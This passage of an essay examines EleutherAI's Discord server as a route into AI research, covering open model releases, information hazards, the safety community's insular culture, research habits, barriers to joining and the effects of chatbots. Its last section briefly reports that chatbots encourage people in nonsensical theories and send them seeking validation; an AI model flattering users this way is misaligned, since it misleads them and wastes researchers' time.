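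*Publication decisions for large language models* estimates that EleutherAI would have finished GPT-NeoX-20B about two months sooner if OpenAI had published its training code beforehand, with a 90 per cent range of one to six months. Meta would have finished a model almost nine times as large only about two weeks sooner, because its team was larger and more experienced. These are one person's estimates, but it makes sense that small groups gain most from free code. EleutherAI's own releases presumably also helped small groups most.

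The disagreement is largely about who those small groups are and what they could do. EleutherAI thought that the most dangerous 1 per cent of actors would cause nearly all the harm, and that nobody could keep the technology from them anyway. That is plausible for a model like GPT-3, but less so as models improve, because a few people might then do serious damage with a system they could never have built themselves.

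EleutherAI's founders also had motives other than safety. Biderman wrote in a statement for the US Senate that they thought withholding models such as GPT-3 stifled innovation and research on the models' capabilities and biases. In the discussion of a poll, *How harmful are improvements in AI*, an EleutherAI member said the best outcome would be if somebody used its models to find alignment techniques that still work on superhuman systems. The member's critic agreed that the open model contributed to safety research.

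By the end of 2022, GPT-NeoX-20B was only in a three-way tie for sixth-largest freely available model. EleutherAI decided that researchers no longer needed it for access to large models and turned towards interpretability and alignment. So the Long-Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy, which later funded EleutherAI's interpretability work, were probably judging rather different work.

People who learned on the server could also use their skills for safety research or for other AI work. Members who left for OpenAI included Leo Gao, who went to continue his alignment research, and Ben Wang, who went to work on language models. A newcomer who learns to train large models gains a skill that safety teams need, but other employers want it too and may pay more.

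### Dangerous information in public channels

Phang and colleagues say that EleutherAI thinks seriously before it releases a model but can't examine every message the same way. It relies on its members to share information responsibly.

In July 2021, OpenAI released some image-generating models. According to EleutherAI, OpenAI was willing to release them only because they couldn't generate anything outside the categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Within six days, an EleutherAI member called RiversHaveWings had combined them with CLIP to produce pictures from written descriptions. No obvious harm followed, and OpenAI's reviewers had also missed the possibility. But a moderator screening for such discoveries would have had to understand this one's importance before anyone else did.

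Leahy chose to work in private instead. EleutherAI joked that he had founded a company where he could legally force people not to share dangerous information, and the company, Conjecture, decided not to publish its models by default. A server that did the same would lose much of its value to learners, who come to read serious discussions. It could keep only a few subjects private, since little of the work that newcomers described, such as cleaning data and studying small models, seems to need secrecy.

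### A community that shares assumptions

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how AI safety became a field with its own ways of producing knowledge. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) examines four ways its ideas developed and spread: online communities, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A Princeton CITP announcement for a talk by Ahmed describes a culture that "fuses their moral convictions and knowledge claims". According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues found close-knit networks, shared jargon, a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk that everyone would come to think alike.

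These findings concern the wider safety community, especially its roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and may not all apply to EleutherAI. But several of EleutherAI's learning activities came from that community, including the alignment reading group's curriculum and the contest on eliciting latent knowledge. The prizes members won in the contest suggest that they could make progress on the problem, but the people who set it had already decided that it was the right one to work on, so the prizes aren't evidence of that.

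In EleutherAI's defence, it disagreed with much of the community on the important question of whether open models were bad for the world. Nora Belrose wrote in EleutherAI's second retrospective that too many people concerned with alignment thought they were. Newcomers on the server could also meet people who were there to generate art or study proteins and had no particular interest in safety. Outsiders can also read a public argument and object to it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes remedies that include compulsory public sharing of research materials, and EleutherAI already shared much of what it produced.

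A server built on the assumption that AI models should be public will mostly attract people who agree. A newcomer in 2023 could have found plenty of members to explain that view, but might have had to go elsewhere to hear the opposite case from someone who believed it.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers who built their own institutions left behind academia's drawbacks and perhaps some of its strengths. The obligation to know the earlier literature is one strength that would be easy to lose.

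### Suspected blind spots in research taste

People who learn on a server might come to prefer experiments that are cheap, quick and easy to code. Some evidence supports this. Phang and colleagues are proud of how soon members could turn a discussion into an experiment. According to the summary of the Open Source Initiative's interview *When hackers take on AI*, Leahy encourages early-career researchers to pick from a "massive orchard" of easy problems in interpretability and safety. Gunness tells beginners they can try things, see what works and find out why afterwards.

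The advice to choose quick experiments is good for beginners, who need early results to learn from. It becomes a blind spot only if they keep choosing quick experiments when they could attempt something harder, and nobody has followed members for long enough to find out whether they do. The preference was not universal, since Pythia and Alignment-Minetest were both slow, ambitious projects. Machine-learning researchers at universities also like quick experiments, so a fair test would have to compare the two groups.

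In one clear case of too little reading, the first version of the sparse autoencoder paper had no related-work section. Gunness notes a plausible cause, which is that someone who joins another person's well-defined project will probably write code and not review literature until they have a project of their own. Gunness also says that some people who get as far as working on papers still do whatever others tell them to. Reading groups help people read more, but they tend to choose new papers, and an idea may already have been tried in an old one.

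The claim that people who learn this way are weak in theory is mostly conjecture. The best evidence comes from outside Discord, in *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*. The fellowship's organiser had earlier led a three-month project in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means to have goals and make decisions. The group spent most of that time getting up to speed and had too little left for research. The organiser then ran the fellowship, which paid its members and selected people with more interest in the subject, with essentially the same result.

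If paid fellows need months before they can start theoretical work, volunteers with a few free evenings will usually pick something else. That would leave a server with few people who can teach theory, even if nobody there looked down on it. EleutherAI's members discussed theoretical problems fairly often, and Gunness expects a project's leader to know more theory than the helpers do. In late 2022, EleutherAI said it had done some theoretical work on alignment and would be excited to do more experiments with a firm theoretical basis. But interpretability offered many more problems that a volunteer could start on that week.

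### People who can't take part

The evidence that this route fails people is strongest for those without free time. EleutherAI's organisers concluded that lack of time held back their own contributors, who were mostly skilled and keen. Gunness, who lives outside the United States, lists the lack of payment among the obstacles, because someone with even a dead-end job has no time left for research at home. Gunness thinks many people could retrain as researchers, but that it would probably take up most of their free time. People with children or two jobs would presumably find it hardest. SOAR at least publishes each project's weekly hours, so applicants can check beforehand whether they have the time.

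Confidence matters too, though the only evidence is Gunness's observation that some newcomers feel like impostors. A server is uncomfortable for them because strangers can read and search for their mistakes, whereas a student can ask a supervisor a foolish question in private. Usernames help a little because they can hide who asked a bad question, but they also keep that person from being recognized for good ones.

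The use of English may well keep people out. Most of EleutherAI's discussions are in writing, which gives people time to look up a word or translate a message, but the jokes and jargon must be hard to follow. Gunness says that most members of such servers are in the United States and that many people in India want to help. Language could explain this pattern, but so could the number of programmers in each country. Some members were interested in other languages, as EleutherAI's Polyglot project trained Korean models and was moving on to languages of South and South-East Asia.

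### What AI assistants have changed

Unlike EleutherAI's first members, newcomers in 2025 and 2026 could ask a chatbot to explain a paper, write code or comment on an idea. Most of what follows comes from Gunness's account of 2025, so it reflects one person's experience, and newer models may behave differently.

Some people now arrive with nonsensical theories because a chatbot has encouraged them. Gunness says they come for validation, usually after ChatGPT or something similar has guided them to the server, and that moderators ban them. A chatbot can help a crank produce pages that look like research, so a reader may take longer to see that the pages have no substance. Gunness fears that a server without quality control could fill up with such people, but thinks later chatbots might tell them their ideas are bad.

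Honest beginners may also suffer. Experts and newcomers already misunderstand each other, and Gunness finds that a message written with ChatGPT's help may not express what the newcomer meant. An expert who has just read several worthless theories is also less likely to answer the next stranger patiently.

Most people still find research servers by word of mouth, which Gunness thinks helps keep cranks out. It also keeps out beginners who don't know anyone and experts who would be useful. Both groups may find the servers more easily when messages from some public channels begin to appear in web search in December 2026. Gunness suggests that newcomers could show their ability with something they have written or a recommendation from a server for learners. Asking for published papers would be circular, since many newcomers join to write their first.

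Chatbots have probably helped self-teachers a great deal. EleutherAI's organisers used to refuse to explain what a transformer was, but learners can now ask a chatbot privately, at any hour and as often as they need. Gunness calls Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's models, a "million dollar tutor". Gunness recommends choosing a recent paper, rebuilding it with the model's help while asking the reason for each choice in the code, and turning to other people when the model gets stuck. After doing this several times, a learner should be able to join a project.

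Gunness also names the main weakness, which is that a chatbot isn't much use to people who don't know what to ask. A learner who asks why the code uses a certain setting will get an answer, but may never ask about the lack of a fair comparison if they don't suspect it. Experienced members of a server will sometimes raise the problem unprompted, and a good supervisor nearly always will. Learners may also let the model do the replication and remember very little of it.

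Coding assistants may have left fewer of the small jobs that newcomers start on, such as cleaning data and documenting software. A project leader with an assistant can now do much of this work in less time than it takes to explain the job to a stranger and check the result, so leaders have less reason to take on beginners. This is an inference, and Gunness doesn't report it happening. In 2025, people who weren't ready for research were still joining projects to clean data, and sometimes learning along the way.

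Assistants also let beginners attempt more. Someone who once needed a month to process a dataset might now do it in a few days and spend the rest of the month checking whether the data is any good. That would be better practice for research, if somebody tells them what to check. But Golding got in because the project needed dull work and he was willing to do it. If projects stop needing that work, anyone running a server who wants beginners will have to invent tasks for them, as SOAR's mentors do, and find people with time to supervise them.
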